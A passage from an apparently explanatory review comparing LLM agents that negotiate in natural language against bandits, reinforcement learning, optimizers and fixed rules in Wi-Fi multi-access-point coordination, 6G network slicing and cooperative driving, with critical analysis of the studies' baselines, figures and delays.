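Language models are not the only way to find out which layout an access point is in. Wojnar and colleagues used multi-armed bandits, simple programs that learn which of several options pays best by trying them. (The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines.)

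Their example shows that the decision can be more complicated than in Fan and colleagues' layouts, where each access point serves a single client. Two access points each serve one client on the outer side and one in the space between them. If both transmit at once to their outer clients, the packets arrive. If either is sending to its inner client, interference from the other destroys that packet. Whether the two can transmit at once therefore depends on which clients their next packets are for. Each access point can send to its outer client, send to its inner client or stay silent, which gives eight combinations in which at least one transmits. Both transmit in four of these, and both packets arrive only when both go to outer clients.

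A bandit tries these combinations and records the average throughput of each. The variant that generally worked best adds a bonus to each average and picks the combination with the highest total. The bonus shrinks each time a combination is tried, so the bandit keeps testing combinations it has rarely tried. To reduce trials in larger networks, Wojnar and colleagues split the choice into levels. The bandit picks the access points first, then the clients and finally the transmit power, so it can reject an incompatible pair of access points without testing every client and power setting.

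In random layouts, this raised total throughput by 80% on average over ordinary CSMA/CA, without giving any client fewer chances to receive. That figure is not directly comparable with the agents' gains, which Fan and colleagues measured in other layouts and against a tuned baseline. But the evidence for bandits is broader. Wojnar and Szott (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scalable Multi-AP Coordination in IEEE 802.11bn Networks*, report that bandits learn good combinations within seconds, readjust when clients move and work on real radios. For larger networks, they describe FM4WiFi, a neural network that generates a complete schedule in under a second and scales beyond 30 access points, whereas Fan and colleagues tested at most three.

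The language agents settled on a strategy within 18 rounds, or 7.2 milliseconds of transmission time, while a bandit may need seconds of trials. However, the agents had far fewer options to choose from and worked examples to guide them, and the 7.2 milliseconds excludes the time the models took to run. The agents also have the advantage of needing no central controller. Wojnar and colleagues' bandits run on one with a wired connection to every access point, which suits a factory or a campus but not neighbouring flats.

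Reinforcement learning can also work without the controller. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate program for each access point. Le Liang and Shi Jin, two of the four authors, also worked on the language agents. The access point that wins the channel collects a message of four numbers from each neighbour and sends them all to the group. Each neighbour then chooses a client and a transmit power. A small neural network produces the four numbers from the access point's recent experience, and training determines what they mean. The messages take about 0.04 Mb/s per access point, on a link that carries 68.8 Mb/s.

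Yu and colleagues also ran the programs without messages, and tested them in layouts for which they had not been trained:

| Version | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| CSMA/CA | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Trained programs without messages | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| Trained programs with messages | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| With messages, trained in a different layout | 1.21 | 1.31 |

These programs got most of their advantage without exchanging the four numbers. The messages added 0.12 and 0.09, much less than the 0.6 that negotiation added for the language agents in their close layout. The layouts differ, so this comparison is rough. But unlike the language agents, the trained programs had learned to behave sensibly on their own, which is probably one reason messages helped them so much less.

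Yu and colleagues also examined how their programs affected the weakest access point. They placed three access points in a row and trained the programs with different rewards. When the reward was the number of packets delivered, total throughput reached about 1.8, but the two outer access points took almost all of the channel. When the reward was larger for deliveries by access points with low recent throughput, and transmit power was penalized after collisions, the total fell to about 1.5 and the middle access point's share was only slightly below the others'. A language agent's prompt could specify the same trade-off, and changing it would not require retraining.

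### The case for sentences

That ease of change is central to Fan and colleagues' argument. They object that small trained models depend on the situations they were trained in and handle only narrow forms of coordination. The last row of the table above supports the first point, since programs moved to a different layout lost about a tenth of their throughput. Yu and colleagues warn that larger changes would require retraining. The language agents worked in close and far layouts, in groups of two and three, without any training in between. The bandits partly answer Fan and colleagues' objection because they learn on site and keep learning.

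Fan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on one access point and DeepSeek-R1 on the other, and report that the two still coordinated effectively. This matters for homes, where neighbours buy equipment from different manufacturers. Two companies' agents could in principle work together without a committee first defining every field, a task that took the Wi-Fi 8 group years and occupied DARPA's contestants throughout their contest. The test was modest, however, because Fan and colleagues changed only the model and give no throughput figure for the mixed pair. Both agents used the same framework, with the same five slots and order of steps, and manufacturers who agreed on these would already have most of a protocol.

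The experiment also gave the agents little to discuss. Every queue was always full, each access point had one client, and the only decision was which of five slots to use. The traffic didn't include urgent video calls or large downloads that could wait. Natural language should be most useful when an access point has an unusual need that no field in a fixed message format covers, and the simulations included no such need. Uneven traffic doesn't necessarily require natural language either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling for Wi-Fi Multi-Access Point Coordination* (2025), a scheduler on the access point that wins the channel polls its neighbours for how much data they have waiting and receives the answers in short control messages.

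A later survey from the same circle of researchers, *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), reprints the GPT-4o results beside the Wi-Fi 6 baseline but adds no new experiment, so the gaps remain. It attributes the gains to slot-by-slot coordination and to avoiding back-off. It also describes a related system in which LLM agents at different transmitters set their power after sharing records of past actions and the rewards these earned. Structured messages could carry those records.

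In their 2025 paper, Liang, Ye and colleagues had already proposed going further. Writing out decisions in natural language causes long delays, so their proposed agents keep the language model's ability to plan but express decisions as structured commands or other compact codes.

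## Network slices that bargain over bandwidth

A language model's response time matters less when an agreement lasts for seconds or minutes, as it can when a mobile operator divides its network into slices. Each slice is a share of the network's capacity reserved for one kind of traffic, with its own service guarantee. In the usual test case, one slice carries high-volume traffic such as video, which must arrive within 50 milliseconds, and the other carries traffic such as safety warnings between vehicles, which must arrive within 10 milliseconds. An LLM agent represents each slice, and the two agents negotiate how to divide the capacity.

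Fan and colleagues' access points all worked towards the same score, but the goals of network slices partly conflict. Giving one slice more bandwidth shortens its delays but leaves less for the other, and every megahertz in use uses power. In *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026) gave their agents 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of processor capacity to divide.

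Data wait in two queues, first for a computer near the base station to process them and then for the radio to send them. If each hertz carries 6 bits per second, 10 MHz carries 60 Mb/s, which is more than enough for a slice that produces 40 Mb/s. But if a burst raises the traffic to 60 Mb/s while poor reception lowers the rate to 5 bits per second per hertz, the radio carries only 50 Mb/s, and its queue grows by 10 megabits every second.

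### From a simulated proposal to an agreement

Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, set out the negotiation step by step:

1. Each agent's software tests possible allocations in a digital twin, a simulation of the slice's queues that predicts delay and power use.
2. The software looks up past agreements in a shared memory.
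3. Each agent makes an opening offer, which is the amount of bandwidth it wants.
4. Code adds up the offers. If they fit within the total and both agents' scores for the deal exceed a threshold, the negotiation ends.
5. Otherwise, code tells each language model which way to move and by how much. A slice that misses its delay limit must ask for more. If the offers exceed the total, or the other slice misses its limit, the agent has to give up capacity. In all other cases it should save energy.
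6. Each model writes a counter-offer, code trims the offer to what is available, and the process returns to step 4.

The steps shrink each round. Suppose the largest step is 10 MHz and the agents have five rounds. In round 2, the basic step is four fifths of that, or 8 MHz. A slice with a delay of 13 ms is 30% over its 10 ms limit, so its agent has to ask for 2.4 MHz more, which is 30% of the basic step.

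The tutorial also includes a conversation from a related experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One agent controls a slice's bandwidth and tries to save energy, while the other controls its processor and tries to keep delays short. The bandwidth agent first tested two low-energy allocations, but the twin predicted a delay of 10.87 ms for both, and the agent said that no agreement was possible. The processor agent proposed 40 MHz and 45 GHz, with a predicted delay of 3.91 ms and a power use of 20 watts. The bandwidth agent countered with 30 MHz, with a predicted delay of 7.27 ms and a power use of 15 watts, and the processor agent accepted.

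Their sentences mostly restate these numbers. In one message, the explanation gives the predicted delay first as 10.27 ms and then as 3.91 ms. The other agent used the second figure and carried on. A structured message with four numeric fields would have carried everything the deal depended on.

Remembering past agreements made a large difference in this experiment. An ordinary memory returned about five successes for every failure. Chergui and colleagues adjusted it by giving each past failure a search bonus as large as the score for a perfect match with the current situation, and by giving older records more weight. Median energy savings over 30 trials were 12.5% without memory, 27.4% with the ordinary memory and 38.3% with the adjusted one. Conventional software could search the same records, so these results support keeping good records but provide little evidence about dialogue.

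### Average delays and worst delays

An agent that considers only the average delay can accept a deal that occasionally fails. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares such agents with agents that use Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR). At the 95% level, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

Suppose the twin simulates 100 delays for one proposal. Ninety-five of them are 4 ms, and the other five are 10, 12, 14, 20 and 24 ms. The average is 4.6 ms, well within a 10 ms limit. The 95% CVaR is the average of the five longest delays, which is 16 ms. This is over the limit, so an agent that uses CVaR would ask for more bandwidth.

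In the experiment, the level was 99.999%, so only the worst delay in 100,000 should count. The agents ran on a telecoms language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and divided 100 MHz of bandwidth and 100 GHz of processor capacity. They had up to five rounds in each of 200 trials:

| | Agents using the average | Agents using CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the 10 ms guarantee | 11 | 0 |
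| 99.999th-percentile delay, strict slice | 7.4 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 99.999th-percentile delay, high-volume slice | 17.6 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Energy savings in most trials | 26–30% | 2–15% |

The agents that used CVaR kept the guarantee by holding spare capacity, which uses more power. Zero violations in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, far above one in 100,000. The percentile and violation figures probably measure different things, because if only one delay in 100,000 exceeded 7.4 ms, 11 violations of a 10 ms limit in 200 trials would be almost impossible.

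The comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR, because the two kinds of agent also had different targets. The code treated an average-based proposal as satisfactory only if the predicted average lay between 9.5 and 10 ms. Below 9.5 ms, it counted the slice as having too much capacity. This rule pushes the average close to the limit, where ordinary fluctuations are bound to cause violations. For the CVaR agents, the code set the target at 80% of the limit and accepted a CVaR between 5.6 and 8 ms. It also raised the estimated risk when the simulated delays varied widely. An agent that used the average but aimed for a lower value, such as 5 ms, might also have kept the guarantee, but Chergui and colleagues did not include one.

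Bandwidth was not very scarce either. The slices normally produced 90 and 40 Mb/s of traffic, which needs about 22 of the 100 MHz at average reception. Bursts and safety margins add to that, but most of the time each agent was probably weighing its own delays against power use and had little need to take bandwidth from the other.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect on energy. It used a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and let the agents divide 550 Mb/s of radio throughput and a processor. With either way of reasoning, the strict slice's 99.999th-percentile delay stayed within 10 ms. CVaR cut the other slice's 99.999th-percentile delay from about 77 to 49 ms and raised median energy savings from 3.5% to 5.5%. The extra energy use in the first experiment may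 therefore have come from its targets and margins. But the follow-up simulated each proposal only 100 times. If the agents took the 99.999% CVaR directly from those samples, it was the longest of the 100 delays.

The study with 60 MHz calculated CVaR from a formula instead. If delays follow an exponential distribution, as they do in a simple queue, then

CVaR = average delay × (1 − ln *s*)

where *s* is the share of worst cases. For one case in 100,000, the factor is about 12.5. Keeping CVaR below 10 ms is then the same as keeping the average below 0.8 ms. In this version, an agent could follow the average alone and make identical decisions, as long as it had the stricter limit.

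### Opening offers that stuck

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they heard first. Chergui and colleagues report the same tendency in their agents. In the baseline, the software searched the digital twin for the smallest bandwidth that met the slice's CVaR limit, and the agent opened with roughly that amount. Over 200 trials, the agents stayed near these offers and reserved more capacity than they needed. Energy savings levelled off at about 12%.

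The remedy was to draw each opening offer at random from a Weibull distribution, a curve with a single peak and an adjustable width, cut off at both ends. The software first removes a 5% buffer from the computed minimum. If that leaves 20 MHz for the high-volume slice and 10 MHz for the strict one, the offers are as follows:

| Slice | Fixed offer | Range of random offers | Most likely offer |
|---|---|---|---|
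| High-volume | 21 MHz | 12–22 MHz | 18 MHz |
| Strict | 10.5 MHz | 8.5–11 MHz | 9.8 MHz |

With random offers, median savings rose to about 17.5%, and the best trials reached 25%. The agents achieved this by letting delays on the high-volume video slice rise from about 10 ms to as much as 25 ms, still well within its 50 ms limit. Delays on the strict slice stayed within 10 ms.

It is less clear that randomness was responsible, because the random offers were also lower. They averaged about 17.7 MHz for the high-volume slice in this example, compared with 21 MHz for the fixed offer. A fixed offer of 18 MHz would show how much of the gain comes from asking for less, but the study did not include one. The result also implies that the twin's "minimum" was too high, since the agents later met the same limits with less bandwidth, so correcting the twin would be a more direct remedy.

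The experiment also does not show that the language model kept the agents near their first offers. In the random condition, the prompt required the model to propose exactly the number the software had drawn. Code then set the direction and size of every step, and the agents had at most five rounds to move. A program that followed the same steps without a language model might have stayed just as close to its first offer.

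The paper also has a theorem about when a poor opening offer does harm. Let *d* be the squared distance, in MHz, between the opening offer and the best allocation. With the constants that fit the simulations, the loss in an agent's score is at most

- 0.05 × *d*, if the opening offers together fit within the 60 MHz;
- 1.2 / (1 + 0.03 × *d*), if they exceed it.

In the first case, the loss from an offer 2 MHz from the best one is at most 0.2. In the second, the loss is at most 1.07 for an offer 2 MHz too low, but at most 0.3 for one 10 MHz too low. When demand exceeds supply, the rules force both agents to concede, and a slice can end up with less bandwidth than it needs. A low opening offer makes that less likely. The argument concerns numbers and concession rules, so it would apply equally to agents that exchange no words.

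### A mediator and an optimizer

Researchers at EURECOM, a French engineering school, added a mediator that belongs to the network operator. *MAESTRO*, by Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein, describes their earlier system, in which several businesses share a base station. The businesses' agents negotiate a single number, the throughput that the base station should provide, rather than dividing the bandwidth. One business wants low throughput to save money, while another wants high throughput for quality. In each round, every agent sends the mediator a figure with its reasons, and the mediator replies with a summary and a suggested direction. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the test network was a real 5G base station with 40 MHz of bandwidth and a maximum throughput of 134 Mb/s.

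In the first test, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues had two agents negotiate without an optimizer. They changed only the personalities in the prompts and ran 50 negotiations for each pair of personalities. A fair compromise would have been about 50 Mb/s. Two normal agents settled at 55 Mb/s. When the cost-cutting agent was easy to manipulate and its opponent was "toxic", the result was 100 Mb/s. Two disagreeable agents ended up at 52 to 57 Mb/s, and two toxic agents did not cooperate.

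So a change of tone changed the outcome by 45 Mb/s, even though neither business's needs had changed. When one company owns the slices, this is a minor problem that better prompts can fix. It is more serious when competitors own them, because each has a reason to make its agent stubborn. Pressure would not affect a fixed formula that used only the requested figures, though companies could still game it by inflating their requests.

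The second test added an optimizer, a program that calculates the best compromise from a formula. Without it, the agents' deals missed the computed optimum by 8 Mb/s on average. The deals came closer when the mediator passed on the program's answer as a suggestion, and matched it when the mediator gave it as a firm instruction. The match is unsurprising, since the deals were measured against that same answer. The researchers prefer suggestions because the optimizer may only approximate the true optimum and cannot interpret what a business means by its request.

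In the successor system, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, give the formula. Each tenant loses points according to the square of the gap between the result and its request. The mediator penalises disagreement between tenants and distance from its own target. If all tenants care equally, the average of their proposals settles at

(2*α* × average request + *β* × mediator's target) / (2*α* + *β*)

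Here *α* is the weight on the tenants' requests and *β* the weight on the target. The published listing starts with *α* = 7 and *β* = 0.5. If three tenants request 10, 50 and 100 Mb/s and the mediator's target is 50, the result is 53.2 Mb/s, almost exactly the average request.

The optimizer repeats this calculation 100 times with slightly altered requests, which takes less than a millisecond, and produces a range that probably contains the optimum. Each agent's prompt includes the range and an instruction to stay within it or justify any exception. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein also ran the optimizer by itself, which makes this the one slice study here that directly compares negotiating agents with an optimizer:

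| Method | Average error | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with optimizer | 0.6 Mb/s | 10 s |
| Well-tuned optimizer alone | 0.9 Mb/s | about 0 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B with optimizer | 1.3 Mb/s | 35 s |
| GPT-4o alone | 9.0 Mb/s | 10 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 18.5 Mb/s | 35 s |
| Badly tuned optimizer alone | 22.0 Mb/s | about 0 s |

According to the paper's summary, optimizers cut decision errors fivefold, but in the negotiations they cut errors by a factor of 8 to 19, depending on the model. The fivefold figure seems to reflect a separate experiment in which the model adjusts a controller. With 20 agents, the median error stayed below 1.3 Mb/s with the optimizer's range and reached as much as 22 Mb/s without it.

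However, conversation gained only 0.3 Mb/s over the well-tuned optimizer and took ten seconds longer. Even that gain is doubtful, because the error is averaged over all rounds, and the optimizer's early steps before it converged may have made its result look worse. The badly tuned optimizer did worse than any language model, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on an optimizer. But the agents that did well were guided by a good optimizer, and the comparison does not include agents guided by a bad one.

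In a demonstration on their test network, the researchers also replayed changes in reception recorded from moving vehicles. Three tenants requested 100, 50 and 10 Mb/s and agreed on 51. When reception collapsed, they lowered their requests to 20, 20 and 0 and settled on 13, the average rounded down. They later agreed to switch the service off for 100 seconds, then returned to 55 Mb/s when reception recovered. Over the whole route, they used 44% less radio capacity than a rule that always aimed for 55 Mb/s. However, that rule kept aiming for a rate the channel could not deliver, and part of the saving came from providing no service. A rule that lowered its target when reception dropped would have been a stronger baseline.

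*Agoran* (2025), a later system in the same line, gives still more of the work to the optimizer, which prepares a list of good offers for the agents to discuss. Because the list already contained suitable offers, the agents had little left to negotiate. In all four phases of the test, three tenants' agents and the mediator agreed on an offer within one round of structured messages.

### The part left to the language model

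In the two-agent systems, code predicts the delays and checks each deal. In the anchoring study, it also computes the concessions. In the tail-risk experiment, the model proposes one target per round, and a control routine then adjusts bandwidth and processor capacity until the proposal meets the limit or no capacity remains. None of these studies reports a run in which the code makes the proposals by itself, although researchers have run such tests in trade games.

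In their tutorial, Chergui and colleagues defend comparing their agents only with variants of the same agents. They cite the view that comparing language models with specialised reinforcement-learning programs is often a "category error", because language models suit open-ended tasks and the specialised programs suit narrow, fast ones. That may hold for an agent that also diagnoses faults and reads operators' instructions. But dividing 60 MHz between two slices is a narrow task with a numerical score, and an operator would want to know whether a simpler program does it better.

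Such a program needs only a simple search. Because delay falls as bandwidth rises, it can find the smallest sufficient bandwidth by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding the half that cannot contain the answer. Ten tests narrow a range of 60 MHz to less than 0.1 MHz. If the two slices' minimums fit within the total, no negotiation is needed, because extra bandwidth would only use more power. If they don't fit, one slice must get less than it needs, and a priority rule can determine which one as well as a conversation can.

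The case for negotiation is stronger when the slices belong to different companies. A central optimizer needs everyone's traffic data, which competitors may refuse to share, whereas an agent can keep its simulation private and reveal only its offers. Carballo González and colleagues design their system for several operators and describe the conflict between coordination and secrecy as an open problem, but their experiment does not test it. Purely numerical offers would reveal even less than sentences that give reasons.

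Some recent designs use a language model without bargaining. In *CoSlice* (2026), a trained program controls each slice, and a language model adjusts how heavily each program weighs its service guarantee against its use of radio capacity. Adding this coordinator to otherwise independent slices reduced average and extreme violations of the guarantees on the same traffic.

*Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to read instructions from people. When an operator reports a fire, the model raises the fire brigade's priority to 9 out of 10, which gives the brigade's slice a larger budget and higher bids. Every 30 seconds, ordinary code runs an auction in which the highest bidder gains capacity, pays the second-highest bid and cannot push any other slice below a guaranteed minimum. The researchers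 kept the model out of the auction because it is slow and may answer the same question differently each time.

They ran the system 30 times on a real 5G cluster with 35 Mb/s to share. Each rise in priority changed the bids and the bandwidth within one auction round, and the slices together held 34.7 Mb/s on average. The operator's wishes did not fully determine the outcome. The ambulance service reached the highest priority, 10, but only for the last third of the run and partly in competition with the police, and it ended with the lowest average video quality of the three. Prediger and colleagues did not compare the auction with negotiating agents or a fixed division. Their design uses language to turn an event that nobody wrote a rule for into a priority that code can use, which the numbers in an offer cannot do.

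## Vehicles that talk about who goes first

At a junction or a merge, the shared resource is a stretch of road, and the schedule is the order in which vehicles cross it. Cars that enter the same stretch at once may crash, whereas a radio can resend a packet lost in a collision. Traffic rules normally settle the order. In *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025), each vehicle in a group instead uses a language model to propose an order that suits its own safety and speed, and a model then resolves the differences between the proposals. Settling the order within groups first helps avoid circular results, where A waits for B, B for C and C for A.

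The most detailed experiments on cars that talk come from the Talking Vehicles project of Peter Stone's group at the University of Texas at Austin and its partners. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, and the team's *CoopReflect* (2026) gives the full results.

### What each car sees and does

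The cars drive through six accident-prone scenes in CARLA, a simulator with realistic vehicle physics. In three, one vehicle can see a danger that another cannot, such as a car that is hidden behind a queue of traffic and running a red light. In the other three, two vehicles need the same piece of road because one has to overtake a broken-down truck through the oncoming lane, merge onto a highway, or cross a stream of traffic to reach an exit.

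Every half second of simulated time, the LLM agent in each car receives a text with its task, its speed, the traffic light and the vehicles visible from its position. Ordinary code generates this text from the simulator's data, so the agent doesn't have to interpret camera images. The text also includes messages from the last two seconds. The agent reasons in writing, then outputs a driving command, such as "go", "stop" or "slow down", and a message for nearby vehicles. Conventional software turns the command into steering, throttle and braking.

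In one red-light scene, a car is stopped at a green light. A truck with a better view warns that an Audi is approaching against the red at 8.55 metres per second and asks the car to stay where it is. The car's agent reasons that it could normally go on green, but that the Audi makes this unsafe. It outputs "stop" and a message that it will remain stationary until further notice.

An agent earns +1 for arriving, −1 for colliding and 0 for running out of time, and the cooperating group aims for the highest total. The experiment therefore tests coordination towards a common goal, as with Fan and colleagues' access points.

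### Reviewing a failed drive together

Training changes the text in each agent's prompt and leaves the model itself alone. When poor cooperation ends a drive in a crash or a standstill, the simulator reports what went wrong, for instance that two cars collided after two seconds. The agents then hold a joint review, which Cui and colleagues call debriefing:

1. Each agent looks at four moments from its own record. Software draws them at random but favours dangerous ones. An uneventful moment with another car nearby has a weight of 3, while a moment half a second before a crash, with a command that contributed to it, has a weight of 20.5.
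2. One agent proposes a plan for everyone, including who should speak first and how the others should respond.
3. The other agents revise the plan in the light of their own records.
4. Each agent writes a summary for its own role, which goes into its prompt for the next drive.

Training lasts up to 60 drives per scene, or until 20 in a row succeed. GPT-4o-mini drives, and the stronger GPT-4o conducts the reviews.

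### Overtaking a truck, from first message to passage

The agents' notes from the overtaking scene record a complete negotiation. Car A is behind the broken-down truck, and car B, which is in a hurry, is approaching in the opposite lane.

1. A tells B that it intends to overtake and asks B to slow down a little.
2. B acknowledges the request and slows down, but avoids stopping, which could hold up both cars.
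3. A checks that the gap is large enough and only then pulls out.
4. A passes the truck and returns to its own lane as quickly as it safely can.
5. A reports that it is back in lane, and B returns to its earlier speed.

Without the conversation, A would normally have to wait for B to pass. The acknowledgement confirms to A that B received the request, and the check in step 3 protects A if B does not slow down as agreed.

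### Results by scene

Cui and colleagues tested each version on 90 drives per scene, in three runs of 30. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the percentage of collisions in brackets. The remaining cars ran out of time. The trained silent agents reviewed their drives individually.

| Scene | Silent, untrained | Silent, trained | Talking, untrained | Talking, joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
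| Overtaking, oncoming car hidden | 0 (93) | 0 (88) | 4 (91) | 94 (1) |
| Car running a red light | 7 (93) | 6 (94) | 39 (60) | 93 (0) |
| Left turn with blocked view | 7 (93) | 23 (77) | 14 (86) | 92 (7) |
| Overtaking by agreement | 7 (90) | 37 (33) | 12 (88) | 96 (3) |
| Highway merge | 0 (100) | 84 (15) | 33 (67) | 93 (7) |
| Highway exit | 66 (33) | 67 (33) | 47 (53) | 81 (18) |

Untrained agents often left information the other car needed out of their messages, and the receiving car often failed to act even on messages that made sense. At the highway exit, untrained agents did worse with messages than without them.

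In the first three scenes, training without messages helped little because the car still could not see the vehicle hidden behind a truck. Messages gave it that vehicle's position and speed, which a structured message could also carry.

The evidence for negotiation is more mixed. In the overtaking scene, jointly trained talking agents succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 43% for talking agents that had reviewed their drives individually and 37% for trained silent agents. At the merge, however, training raised the silent agents' success rate from 0 to 84%. The jointly trained talking agents reached 93%, but results varied so much between the three runs that the difference could be due to chance. When the cars started from random positions, the best silent agents merged successfully 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the jointly trained talking agents.

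The baselines included neither a fixed right-of-way rule nor a structured message between vehicles. The one system without a language model, Coopernaut, shares processed laser-scanner data that only a matching neural network can interpret. It succeeded in 81 to 91% of the hidden-danger scenes, but it worked from raw sensor data, while the language agents received accurate descriptions. An obvious baseline for the overtaking scene would be a rule that whoever leaves their lane must wait for oncoming traffic. The rule might prevent most of the crashes, with some delay, and it would be a stronger baseline than language models that don't communicate, which crash nine times out of ten.

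Training also moved some agents towards a fixed vocabulary. In one run, the truck's warnings shrank to "hold" and "go" because the models had trouble interpreting each other's more elaborate messages. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives. It succeeded in 89 to 100% of the negotiation scenes, and its messages in the overtaking negotiation averaged 28 bytes. In a harmless version of the hidden-car scene, however, it succeeded only 14% of the time. It never collided, but it usually waited until time ran out.

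### Dialogue against a right-of-way rule

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLMDriver*, did include a fixed rule, which they built on traffic norms. In their system, software predicts which cars are on conflicting paths and puts them in a group. The cars take turns to send messages of up to 18 words. An evaluator then scores the plan for safety and progress, using the cars' predicted paths, and for how far the cars agree. Its criticism goes into the next round. The tests had two to eight cars on 46 simulated routes, first alone and then among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles:

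| Success rate | Rule | Dialogue | Rule, other road users present | Dialogue, other road users present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions (18 routes) | 72% | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| Merges (20 routes) | 90% | 92% | 80% | 85% |
| Lane changes (8 routes) | 25% | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| All routes | 72% | 80% | 57% | 63% |

At junctions, dialogue did no better than the rule, though its six-point deficit when other road users were present is a difference of only one route. (The three rows for dialogue without other road users imply a total of about 77%, not 80%.) Dialogue had its clearest lead in lane changes, but there were only eight of those routes. One likely reason is that traffic rules set a clear order at a junction but a less clear one when several cars side by side want to swap lanes. The prompt also gave the agents some of these rules, telling left-turning cars to yield to cars going straight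 and merging cars to yield to those already in the lane.

Much of the gain over the rule came from the evaluator. Without its feedback, the talking cars succeeded on 65% of all routes, compared with 72% for the rule. Scores for safety and progress raised this to 74%, and adding a score for agreement raised it to 80%. When Liu and colleagues removed both the feedback and the grouping that limited each car to talking with cars it might hit, the cars kept stopping and completed about 10% of their routes.

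*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same types of scene but let each car propose several plans instead of one, and the share of talks that reached agreement rose from 34% to 86%. Its tables leave out the rule, but the 78% success rate it reports at junctions is only slightly above the 72% the rule achieved in the earlier study.

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) compares a language model with several fixed controllers, but its cars do not talk to each other. Approaching cars declare their intended movement and priority, and one central model tells each approach road to go, yield or share the junction at reduced speed. In medium traffic, the average delay per vehicle was 22 seconds with the model, 73 seconds with speed advice based on an imaginary traffic light, 87 seconds when cars reserved crossing slots and 204 seconds with fixed-cycle lights. Near saturation, the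 model's advantage over the best alternative shrank to about two seconds.

The traffic lights may have been a poor baseline. Their delays exceeded three minutes in medium traffic, which is surprising because that traffic used only 63% of their calculated capacity. In an hour of medium traffic, the model judged only about 19 different situations, and software reused those answers nearly 1,600 times. Engineers could review such a short list of answers by hand, or even write it themselves.

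### When the drivers' interests differ

Talk can help when cars or robots don't know how urgent each other's tasks are. *GameChat* (Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra, 2025) simulated robots that meet at doorways and intersections. The robot with the more important task always reached its goal first when the robots could talk, but only half the time when they couldn't. At the intersection, talking robots also finished over 20% sooner than robots using the best earlier method. The robots could have conveyed the same information by sending a single number for urgency, and either way the method depends on honest reports.

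Agents told to be aggressive reach agreement much less often than agents told to be fair. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent bargained for all the self-driving cars on a road and another for all the human-driven ones. Each claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal if their claims totalled no more than 100% within five rounds. When both had traffic knowledge and instructions to be aggressive, they agreed in 32% of 135 trials. With instructions to be fair, they agreed in 99%, but in about a quarter of the trials they left too much of the road unclaimed to pass the study's efficiency test. If talks failed, a fixed rule divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic. That rule always allocates the whole road and needs no negotiation.

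### Messages that people can read

The main argument for vehicles communicating in natural language is that almost anyone can understand it. Cars that use learned codes can cooperate only with cars that use the same codes, which shuts out other makes and human drivers. Cui and colleagues propose natural language as a channel open to all of them. Engineers could also read the messages after an accident. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), language does make a vehicle's intentions easier to inspect, but real use still requires synchronised timing, a reliable link from words to vehicle controls, and safety checks.

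The Talking Vehicles experiments do not yet test this argument. No human drivers took part, and the cars in each test ran the same model and had practised together. The messages averaged up to 300 bytes, or about 50 words, every half second. A person who reads four words a second would need about 12 seconds to read one. The messages also refer to cars by number and give distances from the sender's position, which would mean little to a driver. Helping human drivers also doesn't require sending text over the radio link, because a car could receive a structured "hold" message and read it aloud in the driver's own language.

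Delay is another obstacle. GPT-4o-mini took about ten seconds to make each half-second decision, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in ten seconds. Negotiations in Huang and colleagues' system took 9.5 seconds on average.

Ambiguity can cause a crash even if every car does what it promised. Suppose car A needs five seconds in the oncoming lane at 10 metres per second, and car B is 100 metres away, travelling towards it at 15. B promises to slow down. If it slows to 8 metres per second, the two cars together cover 90 metres in those five seconds, and A gets back in time. If it slows to 13, which also keeps the promise, they would need 115 metres, and they collide unless one of them brakes or swerves. Liu and colleagues' prompt forbids exact speeds and has cars describe only the trend, and a language model then reduces each car's part of the conversation to "stop", "slower", "keep"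 or "faster". A structured message with a field for B's target speed would have let A work out whether the gap was long enough.

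## Language models that work inside a fixed rule, and the time that talking takes

Radios decide who transmits within microseconds or milliseconds, and a language model takes far longer to answer. Negotiations took about ten seconds for Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein's GPT-4o agents and for Huang and colleagues' cars. Conditions may have changed by the time such negotiations end.

### How long an agreement has to last

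Suppose conditions change, the parties talk for *d* seconds, and their new schedule stays valid until *V* seconds after the change. They benefit from it only between *d* and *V*. Compared with an instant agreement, they capture at most

(*V* − *d*) / *V*

of the possible gain, and none if *d* is as long as *V* or longer. The real share is usually lower, because few agreements are perfect and the messages themselves can use up capacity.

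| The schedule stays valid for | Talks of 10 seconds | Talks of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 98% |
| 3,600 seconds | 99.7% | 99.97% |

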